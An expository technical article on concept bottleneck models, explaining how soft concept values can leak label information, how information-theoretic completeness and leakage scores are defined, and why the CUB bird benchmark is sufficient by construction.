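# Choosing the concept set for a concept bottleneck model: when it prevents leakage, and what to do when the set is fixed

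## What is a concept bottleneck model, and what does it mean for one to leak?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that predicts in two steps. It first estimates a list of concepts, which are features that people have names for, such as "bone spurs" in an X-ray or "black wings" in a photograph of a bird. It then predicts the answer, or label, from these estimates alone. A person can therefore look at the concepts behind a prediction and correct any that are wrong. A CBM leaks when its concept estimates carry information that the concepts themselves do not contain, so the label depends on something that the list of concepts does not show.

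Models of this kind existed by 2009, for recognising faces and animals, but neural networks that go straight from image to label soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the design with a simple way to build it into an ordinary neural network. Its first example was grading knee osteoarthritis. The input is an X-ray, the label is a severity grade with four levels, and the concepts are ten clinical findings that radiologists already use for grading, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. For one patient, the model might estimate severe narrowing and no bone spurs, then compute a grade from its ten estimates. The second example, which many later studies reuse, was CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour as the concepts.

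### The two parts and how to train them

Let x be the input, y the true label and c = (c₁, …, cₖ) the true values of the k concepts, which annotators supply for the training examples. The concept encoder g maps the input to predicted concept values, ĉ = g(x). The label predictor f maps those values to a predicted label, ŷ = f(ĉ) = f(g(x)). The model is called a "bottleneck" because f has access to x only through ĉ.

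The values that pass from g to f may be hard or soft. Hard concepts are 0 (absent) or 1 (present). Soft concepts are real numbers, usually the estimated probability that the concept is present or the unbounded score behind that probability (a logit). Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez note in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the most accurate CBMs use soft concepts. A hard model can still allow for uncertainty by averaging the label predictor's output over the possible combinations of 0s and 1s, weighting each by the probability that the encoder gives it.

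Training adjusts g and f to minimize a loss, a measure of error. One loss, L_C, compares predicted concepts with true ones, and another, L_Y, compares predicted labels with true ones. Koh and colleagues tested three ways of using the two losses.

| Training scheme | Concept encoder g minimises | Label predictor f minimises | Error on birds | Error on X-rays (root mean square, in grades) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
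| Independent | L_C(g(x), c) | L_Y(f(c), y) | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | L_C(g(x), c) | L_Y(f(g(x)), y), with g already fixed | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c) | the same sum, at the same time | 19.9% | 0.418 |

Under independent training, f learns from the true concepts and receives the encoder's estimates only when the model is in use. Sequential training fits f to those estimates, so f can adapt to their errors. Joint training also lets the encoder adapt to f, and the weight λ sets how much concept accuracy counts. As λ approaches zero, the concept labels stop affecting training and the model becomes an ordinary network, while as λ grows without limit, the joint model approaches the sequential one. On the bird data, joint training closed more than half of the gap to an ordinary network, whose error was 17.5%. Its concept error was 3.1%, against 3.4% for the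 other two schemes, so the drawback of joint training did not show up in the usual accuracy figures.

### Interventions

An intervention replaces a predicted concept value with the correct one and recomputes the label. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image, she can set that concept to "absent" and get a new grade. This helps most when concepts are easier to judge than labels. For example, many people can see that a bird's wing is red but can't name the species. Users can also intervene to ask what-if questions, such as whether the grade would still be severe if the joint space were normal. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, adds that experts can use interventions to give the model hints, such as a finding the radiologist already knows about, in a vocabulary they share with the model.

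Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections with the annotations in their datasets. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. When all ten were corrected, the independent model did best, because its label predictor had trained on true concept values. But full correction is unlikely in practice. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that a model may have hundreds of concepts and that an overseer will usually check only a few.

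### Measuring information

Information theory gives "extra information" an exact meaning. The lecture notes *CS5275 Lecture 8* (Scarlett, 2025) introduce entropy, H(Y), as the average uncertainty about a quantity Y, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has 0.

Suppose that someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and calls out the result, but gets it wrong one time in ten. Call the toss Y and the report C. After hearing the report, a listener is still somewhat uncertain, by 0.47 bits on average. This remainder is the conditional entropy H(Y | C). The mutual information between report and toss is the uncertainty that the report has removed:

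I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

Now add a clear photograph X of the coin where it fell. Conditional mutual information measures how much the photograph adds for someone who has already heard the report:

I(Y; X | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, X) = 0.47 − 0 = 0.47 bits.

In the opposite order the result is zero, because the report adds nothing for someone who has seen the photograph. In a CBM, Y is the label, C the true concepts and X the input. A concept set is sufficient when I(Y; X | C) = 0, meaning that the input provides no information about the label beyond what the concepts provide.

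The data processing inequality, a theorem from the same notes, states that processing a quantity cannot increase the information it holds about something else. The encoder computes its concept values from the input, so those values can never hold more information about the label than the input does. Leaked information therefore comes from the input, and it reaches the label predictor through the value of a concept it does not belong to.

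### Two kinds of leakage

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) defines leakage as the passing on, by the concept layer, of information about the label that the concept annotations do not contain. Other work includes information about other concepts as well. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, accordingly distinguish two kinds. With Cᵢ for the true value of concept i and Ĉᵢ for its predicted value, they are:

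- **Concepts-task leakage:** I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y). The predicted concept carries more information about the label than the true concept does.
- **Interconcept leakage:** I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ), for two different concepts i and j. The predicted concept carries more information about another concept than the true concept does.

Both comparisons allow for real correlations. Birds with black wings often have black tails, so the true value of one concept already carries some information about the other, and only information beyond that counts as leakage. The interconcept score that Parisini and colleagues build on this idea compares a pair of predicted concepts with a pair of true ones. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark paper, applied their scores to a single training run of a standard CBM and found concepts-task leakage of 0.052 and interconcept leakage of 0.012.

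Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage for the whole set at once, as I(Y; Ĉ | C), the information the predicted concepts add about the label once all the true concepts are known. The two definitions can disagree. For example, a label might be positive when concept 1 or concept 2 is present, with the concepts independent and each present half the time. The true value of concept 1 carries 0.31 bits about the label. If its predicted value also encodes concept 2, it can carry the full 0.81 bits, which is leakage by the first inequality. Makonnen and colleagues' measure is zero here, because the true concepts together determine the label. When Parisini and colleagues trained a soft joint CBM on an "or" task of this form with λ = 0.01, the predicted value of the first concept did become a very strong predictor of both the label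 and the second concept.

Ordinary training does not prevent leakage. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) observe in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the concept loss requires each component of the model to hold all the information about its concept, but does not stop it from holding other information. In the worst case, a single component could encode the entire input and still satisfy the requirement.

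### Cats, dogs, fur and tails

Havasi and colleagues illustrate leakage with an animal classifier that has the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so a label predictor given the true concepts could only guess between the two animals. But if the concepts are soft and the encoder and label predictor are trained jointly, the encoder might output, say, 0.96 for fur and 0.94 for tail when the image shows a cat, and the reverse for a dog. Both concepts are still correct by any ordinary standard, yet the label predictor can identify the species every time by checking which number is larger. If cats and dogs are equally common, the true value of "fur" carries 0 bits about the species, while the predicted value carries the full 1 bit needed to identify it.

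The training objective favours this outcome. Under the usual logarithmic loss, the encoder's small distortion raises the concept loss by about 0.0001 compared with outputting 0.95 for both concepts on every image, but the label loss can fall from 0.69, the value for pure guessing, almost to zero. In this example, λ would have to exceed 6,000 for the distortion to increase the total loss. Koh and colleagues used λ = 1 for the X-rays and λ = 0.01 for the birds. Hard concepts prevent this kind of leakage because 0.96 and 0.94 both round to 1. Independent training also prevents it because the label predictor never learns to use the small differences.

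Real models behave similarly. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained X-ray models with only one concept each. A predictor that received the true value of that concept had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint CBMs had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, which are too low to be explained by the value of a single concept. Margeloiu and colleagues judged that sequential training roughly matched the predictor with true values, although its error was slightly lower for nine of the ten concepts.

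Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that soft concepts can leak even when the encoder finishes training before the label is used. Their task was to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, and their two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the data, so both concepts were always false and accuracy should have been 50%. A sequential CBM reached 69%, because the estimated probability of "four" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and everything else, and that distance varies with the shape of the digit. Joint training therefore strengthens leakage but is not its only source. Hard concepts carry much less information, though Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random hard concepts can capture more about the data than one would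 expect.

Newer designs also leak. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports strong leakage in a label-free CBM, where pretrained models rather than human annotators name and score the concepts. The label predictor there also gets class information from continuous concept values.

### What leakage costs

The first problem with leakage is that it makes the model's explanation misleading. A user of the animal classifier sees "fur 0.96, tail 0.94, therefore cat" and may conclude that fur and a tail make the animal a cat, although dogs have both. To understand the prediction, the user would need to know what extra information the encoder put into those numbers and how the label predictor uses it. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts that describe a local biopsy, such as tumour grade, when the right treatment also depends on whether the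 cancer has spread. If the value for tumour grade also encodes the spread, a clinician cannot supervise the decision because they cannot see what it is based on.

Leakage can also cause interventions to make predictions worse. Suppose the model correctly classifies a dog with fur at 0.94 and tail at 0.96. A user confirms that the animal has fur and sets that value to 1. Fur now exceeds tail, so the model changes its answer to "cat". Making this true correction on every image would lower accuracy from 100% to 50%. Koh and colleagues saw a milder form of this effect in an X-ray model with λ = 0.01, where replacing predicted concepts with true ones slightly raised the error. Verghese and colleagues call such a result intervention harm.

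Researchers disagree about how often leakage causes these harms. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that it can damage interventions but shows that some leaky models improve steadily as users correct them, and argues that claims of lost interpretability mean little without an agreed way to measure interpretability. In the animal example, which fits part of this view, the correction did harm because the extra information was in the number that the user overwrote.

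The example also depends on a poor list of concepts. If the designer had included "retractable claws", which cats generally have and dogs lack, the true concepts would have separated the species, and distorting them would have helped the model very little. The designer has to choose the concepts because the architecture doesn't supply them. Koh and colleagues could take their ten X-ray concepts from an established grading procedure, but many tasks have no such procedure. Which concepts would prevent leakage? What can practitioners do when the set is fixed, either because the annotations already exist or because nobody can name what is missing?

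## When does a concept set contain enough information for the task?

A concept set is sufficient when I(Y; X | C) = 0, which means that a person who knew the true value of every concept could learn nothing more about the label from the input. The concepts "fur" and "tail" are not sufficient for telling cats from dogs, because a photograph of the animal adds a full bit of information about the label.

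Havasi and colleagues call this condition the Markovian assumption, after Markov chains, in which each step depends only on the step before it. Here the chain runs from input to concepts to label. Equivalently, p(y | c, x) = p(y | c), meaning that once the concepts are known, seeing the input doesn't change the probability of any label. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that most concept-based models rely on this assumption implicitly.

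The condition matters because it puts a ceiling on leakage. For the predicted concepts Ĉ, the data processing inequality gives

I(Y; Ĉ | C) ≤ I(Y; X | C).

Makonnen and colleagues use the left side to measure leakage for a whole concept set. If the right side is zero, so is the left, however the model is trained. A sufficient set rules out only the leakage of information that the set as a whole lacks. One predicted concept can still carry information that belongs to another concept in the set, as in the "or" task described earlier.

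### Labels with random errors

Verghese and colleagues use a stricter definition. They call a concept set incomplete whenever H(Y | C) > 0, so a complete set must determine the label exactly. The two definitions are related by

H(Y | C) = I(Y; X | C) + H(Y | C, X).

After someone learns the concepts, also seeing the input could remove some of their remaining uncertainty about the label, but not the rest.

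Suppose a clinic grades a scan "severe" exactly when a certain finding is present, but a clerk types the wrong grade for one scan in ten, at random. Someone who knows whether the finding is present still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the recorded grade, so H(Y | C) = 0.47. Looking at the scan doesn't help, because nothing in it shows whether the clerk made a mistake, so I(Y; X | C) = 0. The concept set is therefore sufficient, although it fails the stricter test, H(Y | C) = 0. The weaker condition is the right one for preventing leakage, since an encoder cannot pass on information that its input does not contain.

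The definitions coincide when the input determines the label, because H(Y | C, X) is then zero. Verghese and colleagues assume this in their theory, where the known and unknown concepts can all be read from the input and together determine the label. But their synthetic experiment adds random noise before computing the label, so H(Y | C) would stay above zero even if the model had every relevant concept. Almudévar and colleagues also treat the two conditions as equivalent, writing that the Markovian assumption fails when the concepts do not fully determine the label, "or equivalently" when p(y|c) differs from p(y|c, x). The conditions are not equivalent for labels that people assign inconsistently, such as disease grades, where no list of concepts could bring H(Y | C) to zero.

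### The completeness score

A concept set that falls short may lack a little information or nearly all of it. Havasi and colleagues measure how far it falls short with a completeness score:

completeness = I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X).

The numerator is the information that the concepts provide about the label. The denominator is the information that the concepts and the input provide together. By the chain rule of information theory, I(Y; C, X) = I(Y; C) + I(Y; X | C), so the score equals

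I(Y; C) / (I(Y; C) + I(Y; X | C)).

Because mutual information is never negative, the denominator is at least as large as the numerator, and the score lies between 0 and 1. It equals 1 exactly when I(Y; X | C) = 0, and 0 when the concepts are independent of the label. In the clinic example, if half of the scans show the finding, the numerator and the denominator are both 0.53 bits, so the completeness score is 1 despite the clerk's errors.

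We can't compute these quantities exactly for photographs or patient records because we don't know the true probabilities, but we can estimate them from a predictor's logarithmic loss. This loss is −log q, where q is the probability the predictor assigns to the correct label. If the predictor outputs the true conditional probabilities, its average loss equals the conditional entropy. Subtracting a predictor's average loss from H(Y) therefore estimates the mutual information.

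Havasi and colleagues obtain both estimates from a single CBM with a side-channel, a set of unnamed variables z that the model learns alongside the concepts. The model is given the true concepts for both estimates. For the denominator, it infers z from the input. For the numerator, a small extra network predicts z from the true concepts, so z carries no other information from the input. Real predictors are imperfect, and their loss on new data tends to exceed the true entropy, so both estimates tend to be too low and their ratio can be too high or too low.

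To test the completeness score, Havasi and colleagues withheld concepts from two tasks. The first task was to predict an early warning score for hospital patients, which runs from 0 to 15 and adds up points for abnormal vital signs. Severe low blood pressure adds 3 points, for example, and a mild fever adds 1. Its 22 concepts fall into five groups, one for each vital sign. The second task was to identify birds in CUB, with groups such as wing colour. Completeness rose in both tasks as they supplied more groups and reached 1 once the concepts held all the information about the label.

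A score of 1 does not guarantee an accurate model, because the encoder still has to predict the concepts. The hospital concepts determine the warning score exactly, yet the best of these models predicted that warning score correctly for only 48.5% of the test examples and all 22 concepts correctly for 41.0%.

### One missing concept out of three

To illustrate the score, suppose there are three independent concepts, each present half the time, and the input shows all three clearly. The label is positive when at least two of them are present. This happens half the time, so H(Y) = 1 bit.

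Now remove the third concept from the list. The two that remain agree in half of all cases, and their agreement settles the majority. In the other half, one is present and the other absent, so the label equals the third concept, which the list does not include. Anyone who has only the list faces a fair coin toss in these cases. The remaining uncertainty is

H(Y | C) = ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5 bits.

The input would remove all the uncertainty about the label that remains once the concepts are known, so I(Y; X | C) is also 0.5 bits. The concepts provide the other 0.5 bits, so completeness is 0.5 / 1 = 0.5. The best predictor that uses only the concepts is always right when the two concepts agree and right half the time when they don't, which gives an accuracy of 75%.

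Another common measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with a tie counting as half. The natural score here is the number of listed concepts present, which is 1 or 2 with equal probability for a positive example and 0 or 1 with equal probability for a negative one. The two examples tie only when both score 1, which happens a quarter of the time, and otherwise the positive example ranks higher. The AUC is therefore ¾ + ½ × ¼ = 0.875. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a neural network on two true concepts in this task and measured exactly this AUC. Their jointly trained CBM with the same two concepts exceeded this ceiling by leaking.

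The same arithmetic works for lists of other lengths:

| Concepts on the list | Uncertainty left (bits) | Completeness | Best accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.5 |
| One | 0.81 | 0.19 | 75% | 0.75 |
| Two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% | 0.875 |
| All three | 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 |

The three concepts play identical roles in the task, but the first adds 0.19 bits, the second 0.31 and the third 0.5, because the information a concept adds depends on which others are already in the set.

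### Completeness measured by accuracy

An older definition of completeness uses accuracy instead of information. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, wanted to know whether a set of concepts explains the predictions of a network that someone has already trained. Their concepts are directions in one of the network's internal layers, and an input's concept scores depend on how closely its internal values align with those directions. A small additional network tries to reconstruct the layer from the concept scores alone, and the rest of the original network then makes its prediction from the reconstruction. The completeness score is

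(accuracy from the concepts − accuracy of random guessing) / (accuracy of the original network − accuracy of random guessing).

Yeh and colleagues note that a variant of this score can describe a dataset without reference to any particular model.

Their example of a missing concept is more extreme than the majority task. The label is positive when an odd number of m independent concepts are present. Someone who knows all but one of them can only guess, because the presence of the last concept flips the answer. The score, like Havasi and colleagues', is 0 for any m − 1 concepts and 1 for all m. A designer who added concepts one at a time and kept only those that improved the prediction would never find this set.

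The definitions give different results in the majority task. Accuracy-based completeness is 0.5 with either one or two concepts, so the second concept appears worthless even though it removes 0.31 bits of uncertainty. More seriously, Havasi and colleagues object that a perfect accuracy-based score does not imply that the concepts capture all the information in the input.

A medical example illustrates their objection. Half of all patients have a certain finding on their scan, and nobody without it is ill. For patients with the finding, the scan also shows whether their risk of illness is 90% or 60%, and the two levels are equally common. The best guess for these patients is "ill" at either risk level, so the finding alone gives the same accuracy as the whole scan, 87.5%, and accuracy-based completeness is 1. But the whole scan provides about 0.05 bits more information about illness than the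 finding does, so information-based completeness is 0.92. The usual training loss rewards accurate probabilities as well as correct guesses, so joint training would still favour an encoder that put the risk level into the concept value.

### The same concepts with another task or other data

Whether a concept set is sufficient depends on the label Y and on the probability distribution over inputs, concepts and labels. For example, two of the three concepts in the majority task hold only half of the information about the majority, but they are sufficient for predicting whether at least one of those two is present. Similarly, "fur" and "tail" might separate cats from frogs, but they cannot separate cats from dogs.

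A concept set that contains enough information for one task may therefore not contain enough for a new one. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that designers can hardly identify in advance every concept that future tasks will need. His example is a list of animal concepts that omits "scales", which a model needs to recognise reptiles.

For the same task, a concept set can also be more complete on one dataset than on another. Parisini and colleagues ran the majority task with correlated concepts, so that two of them agree in about 58% of cases instead of 50%. This raises completeness from 0.5 to 0.58 and the best possible accuracy from 75% to 79%. A predictor they trained on the true values of those two concepts reached 78.6%.

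If the third concept always matched the first, the first two would be sufficient. A hospital where two findings always occur together could leave one of them off its list without losing information. If another hospital adopted the list and its patients often had one finding without the other, the input would contain information that the concepts lack. Checking the first hospital's data would not reveal the problem.

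### Why the bird benchmark is sufficient by construction

Much of the evidence about CBMs comes from CUB, where the way the data was prepared guarantees a sufficient set. The original dataset has 312 yes-or-no attributes. According to *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), one annotator looked at each photograph and recorded whether each attribute was present, along with a certainty score from 1 (not observable) to 4 (definitely).

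Koh and colleagues found these labels noisy and replaced them with a majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", every crow photograph received it. They also dropped attributes present in fewer than ten species, because a model struggles to learn an attribute from so few positive examples (*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2023). These steps left 112 concepts.

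After the vote, all photographs of a species share the same 112 concept values. If no two species share all 112 values, a lookup table with 200 rows maps the true concepts to the species without error, so H(Y | C) is zero whatever the photographs show. Parisini and colleagues trained a predictor on the true concepts and reached an accuracy of 1.000. The 112 values are in effect a code for the species, because the vote used the species label to compute them.

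In the knee X-ray data, by contrast, radiologists judged each image separately, so two knees with the same grade can have different findings, and only testing can show whether the ten findings are sufficient. Koh and colleagues' results are encouraging. The independent CBM, whose label predictor never learns to use leaked information, had an error of 0.435 grades, against 0.441 for an ordinary network, so restricting the label predictor to the ten findings did not measurably increase the error.

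Because of how CUB was constructed, missing concepts cannot explain why Koh and colleagues' independent CBM misclassified more birds than their ordinary network. Havasi and colleagues reason the same way about their own experiments. They argue that when the concept set is complete, something other than missing concepts must make a hard CBM perform worse than a soft one, and they trace the problem to the encoder.

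For the same reason, researchers cannot use standard CUB to study what happens when the concepts are insufficient unless they remove some. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a version called CUB-Incomplete, which keeps 22 of the 112 concepts. It also keeps only 9 of the 85 attributes in AwA2, an animal dataset that, like CUB, assigns its attributes to whole classes. The 9 include "stripes", "flippers" and "fierce".

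With 22 concepts, the accuracy of Parisini and colleagues' predictor on true concept values fell from 100% to 83.6% on the bird task. When several species share a row, a predictor can name only one of them correctly. If the species are equally common, the best possible accuracy is the number of different rows divided by 200, so 83.6% corresponds to about 167 rows. Identifying one of 200 species takes 7.6 bits, and the concepts leave between 0.3 and 0.9 bits of uncertainty, depending on how the other 33 or so species are distributed over these rows. Completeness would be between 0.89 and 0.96 if the photographs identify the species. In a task with many classes, accuracy can therefore fall substantially even when completeness is not far below 1.

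The results are very different with the original labels, which annotators recorded for each image. Verghese and colleagues drew 210 sets of 50 attributes from the 312 available, favouring informative attributes in some sets and uninformative ones in others. For each set, they trained a linear classifier to predict the species from the attributes' true values, and divided its loss by that of a classifier that used only how common each species was. A ratio of 0 would mean that the attributes fully determine the species, and a ratio of 1 that they do not help predict it. The 80 sets used in their experiments had ratios from 0.597 to 0.863.

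Even the best set of 50 unvoted attributes thus left about 60% of the uncertainty, while 22 voted ones leave at most about 11%. Part of this difference may come from the linear classifier, which can miss patterns that a more flexible one would find, and part from annotators' errors. Verghese and colleagues also caution that their measure is not a literal fraction of information. But the size of the difference suggests that the vote, more than the attributes, makes CUB sufficient.

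The vote also labels photographs with concepts they do not show. For example, CUB lists a yellow breast even for a bird facing away from the camera. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) reports a user study that, for this reason, used only photographs in which all the relevant body parts were clearly visible. Participants had to tell Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows using six concepts, such as "yellow breast" and "striped breast".

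### How to check a concept set

A designer whose annotators judge each example separately has to test whether the concepts are sufficient. Parisini and colleagues recommend training several label predictors on the true concept values, starting with a linear one and moving to more flexible ones. If none reaches satisfactory accuracy, the concept set is probably incomplete. They also suggest training an ordinary network from input to label, without concepts, to find out how much accuracy the data allow.

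They applied the first part of this check to HAM10K, a set of skin lesion images with 18 concepts that describe the lesions' appearance. The task is to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. A predictor given the true values of all 18 concepts was right 99.9% of the time. When they removed eight concepts, accuracy fell to 84.0%.

Low accuracy can mean that a concept is missing or that the label predictor is too simple. Suppose the label is positive when exactly one of two concepts is present. The two concepts determine the label, but a linear rule can classify at most three of the four possible combinations correctly. If the combinations are equally common, the best linear predictor has an accuracy of 75%, the same as the best possible predictor in the majority task with one concept missing. A more flexible predictor distinguishes the two cases because it reaches 100% when the list is complete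 and stays at 75% when a concept is missing.

Parisini and colleagues measured the effects of an overly simple predictor and of missing concepts on two synthetic datasets of simple shapes. When the label depended on combinations of concepts, linear predictors with the complete list reached 80.7% and 85.9%. When they kept the original labels and removed two concepts, more flexible predictors reached 74.9% and 65.5%. A designer could not tell from these figures alone which problem a dataset has.

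The most flexible predictor for yes-or-no concepts is a table that stores the most common label for each combination of concept values. With 18 concepts there are 262,144 combinations, but HAM10K has only 6,498 images after preprocessing. A very flexible predictor may therefore do badly on new examples because it was trained on too few, even when the concepts are sufficient. It may also do perfectly on its training examples by memorising them, so the comparison has to use examples held out of training.

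Mahinpei and colleagues suggest looking at a trained CBM instead. If soft concept values predict the label better than hard ones, the concepts may be irrelevant to the task or may need refining with experts' help. This sign is not conclusive. The concepts in the hospital data are complete, yet in Havasi and colleagues' experiments a soft joint model reached 48.0% accuracy on that data, against 46.6% for a standard hard model. The hard model estimated each concept separately, so it could not represent which concepts occur together. When Havasi and colleagues let each concept estimate depend on the previous ones, the hard model reached 48.5%.

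The other problem is that the input may not show some of the concepts. As Havasi and colleagues added concepts on the bird data, completeness reached 1 while the accuracy of a predictor given the true concepts was still rising. They explain this by attributes such as belly colour, which may determine the species but not be visible in the photograph.

For example, suppose the three concepts in the majority task describe a bird's wings, beak and belly, and the belly is hidden in every photograph. A list with only the wing and beak concepts then has a completeness of 1, because the photograph adds no further information about the label, and the best accuracy is 75%. Adding the belly concept raises accuracy to 100% for a predictor given the true concept values, but completeness stays at 1, and a model that works from the photographs still cannot exceed 75%. A designer who relied only on accuracy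 with true concepts would conclude that the shorter list was inadequate and add a concept that the encoder can only guess.

A concept that the photograph does not show can raise the completeness score when the score is below 1. Havasi and colleagues say that such concepts do not contribute to completeness, which is true once the score has reached 1. Suppose that the label records two independent features, each present half the time, and that the photograph shows only one of them. An empty concept list has a completeness of 0, and a list with only the hidden feature has a completeness of 0.5. In both cases, the photograph would add 1 bit of information about the label. The gap I(Y; X | C), which measures this added information, is therefore a safer guide than the completeness score.

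A concept that isn't visible in the photograph can mask one that is missing from the list. In the example of birds photographed from behind, if the list contains the wing and belly concepts but not the beak, a predictor given the true concepts has an accuracy of 75%. An ordinary network, which sees the wings and beak, has the same accuracy. The list is insufficient, because anyone with both the true concepts and the photograph would know all three features and could always name the right label, so the photograph adds 0.5 bits of information about the label. But the designer finds no gap in accuracy and might conclude that the list is sufficient.

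The remedy is to train one more predictor on the true concepts and the input together. Subtracting its loss from the loss of the predictor trained on the concepts alone gives an estimate of I(Y; X | C), even if the input doesn't show every concept in the set.

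## What happens when a needed concept is missing?

When the concept set lacks information that the task needs, a CBM with hard concepts and independent training can use little of that information, so it loses accuracy. A soft, jointly trained CBM can keep its accuracy by encoding the missing information in the values of the concepts it has, as in the example of cats and dogs.

### Why joint training rewards leakage

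In the majority task, the label is positive when at least two of three concepts are present. Suppose the list omits the third concept, and the input shows the second and third clearly but leaves slight doubt about the first, so the best estimate of the first concept's probability is always 0.98 or 0.02. If the encoder outputs exactly these estimates, the label predictor can only guess when the two listed concepts disagree, and the average label loss is about 0.37.

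Now suppose the encoder adds 0.01 to the first concept's value when the third concept is present and subtracts 0.01 when it is absent. The value is then 0.99, 0.97, 0.03 or 0.01, so it also encodes whether the third concept is present. A label predictor that has learned this code can reduce the label loss to about 0.05, while the concept loss rises by only 0.003.

The distortion adds little to the concept loss because that loss is lowest at the correct probability and its curve is flat there. The increase from a small shift grows with the square of the shift, so a shift of 0.001 adds about a hundredth as much loss as a shift of 0.01 but conveys the same information. For the distortion to raise the total loss, λ would have to exceed about 110 for the larger shift and nearly 13,000 for the smaller one. In practice, the label predictor limits how small the shift can be, because distinguishing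 0.981 from 0.979 requires a very steep response, which the predictor may not learn.

The model can also learn this code gradually. Suppose the label predictor has learned only that higher concept values make a positive label more likely. When the first concept is present and the second is absent, the label equals the third concept. Slightly raising the first concept's value then improves the prediction if the third concept is present, and slightly lowering it improves the prediction if the third is absent. Because training reduces the loss in small steps, it moves the encoder towards this code from the start.

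### Three models of the majority task

Mahinpei and colleagues observed this leakage in an experiment with three models. They drew three independent coordinates from a normal distribution and defined each concept as whether one coordinate was positive. The model's input consisted of seven numbers: sin(w) + w and cos(w) + w for each coordinate w, and the sum of the three squares. They trained three joint CBMs on 2,000 examples:

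- a model with all three concepts;
- a model with only the first two concepts, and so only two nodes (values that pass to the label predictor);
- a model with the first two concepts and a free node, which had no concept labels and could in principle take up the third concept.

All three models predicted the label well. The two-concept model reached an AUC of 0.999, far above the maximum of 0.875 achievable from the true values of its concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues looked for the extra information by measuring how well each node's value predicted each concept. The concepts are independent, so a node that encodes only its own concept should predict the others with an AUC of 0.5.

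| Model | Nodes 1 and 2, own concepts | Nodes 1 and 2, third concept | Node 3, third concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three concepts | above 0.999 | 0.64 and 0.66 | above 0.999 |
| Two concepts | 0.97 and 0.98 | 0.75 and 0.74 | no such node |
| Two concepts and a free node | above 0.999 | 0.68 and 0.69 | 0.4 ± 0.4 |

A node that ranks its own concept perfectly can reach an AUC of at most 0.75 for another, independent concept. Suppose one example has the first concept but not the third, and another has the third but not the first. Node 1 has to give the first example the higher value to rank its own concept correctly, but the second example the higher value to rank the third concept correctly. Such conflicts make up a quarter of the comparisons used to compute the AUC for the third concept. Both nodes of the two-concept model were therefore close to the maximum.

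The free node did not solve the problem, because the two named nodes still leaked. Its AUC for the third concept varied so much between runs that it must often have been near 0 or near 1. An AUC near 0 is also informative, since it means the node ranks the examples in reverse. The free node therefore probably encoded the missing concept in some runs, but a user could not have relied on it.

In the trained label predictors, leakage also made the first concept look more important than it is. All three concepts count equally in the true rule.

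### Two scores for leakage

Mahinpei and colleagues could test for the missing concept because they had created it. Designers of real models usually have no labels for what is missing, so they need a measure that works without them. Parisini and colleagues propose two. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)] / H(Y)).

The interconcept leakage score (ICL) for concepts i and j is

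ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(Ĉᵢ; Ĉⱼ) / √(H(Ĉᵢ) H(Ĉⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ) / √(H(Cᵢ) H(Cⱼ))).

Dividing by the entropies keeps both scores between 0 and 1. A negative difference, which means the model has learned a concept poorly, counts as 0. The scores for a whole model are averages over all concepts and all pairs.

In the majority task without the third concept, the true value of each listed concept carries 0.19 bits about the label. If both predicted values also encode the third concept, each carries 0.5 bits, and CTL is the difference, 0.31. ICL is 0.5, because each value holds 2 bits and shares 1 of them with the other. If only the first value encodes the third concept, average CTL falls to 0.16 and ICL to 0, although the label predictor still receives information about all three concepts. The scores depend on how the leaked information is distributed as well as on how much there is. Averaging over a hundred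 concepts could hide one that leaks heavily.

Both scores can be zero even when a model leaks. Suppose the label is positive when exactly one of concepts 1 and 3 is present, and the list contains concept 1 and an irrelevant concept 2. If the predicted value of concept 2 also encodes concept 3, the label predictor can predict every label correctly. But CTL is 0 because concept 3 alone gives no information about the label, and ICL is 0 because the two predicted values are independent.

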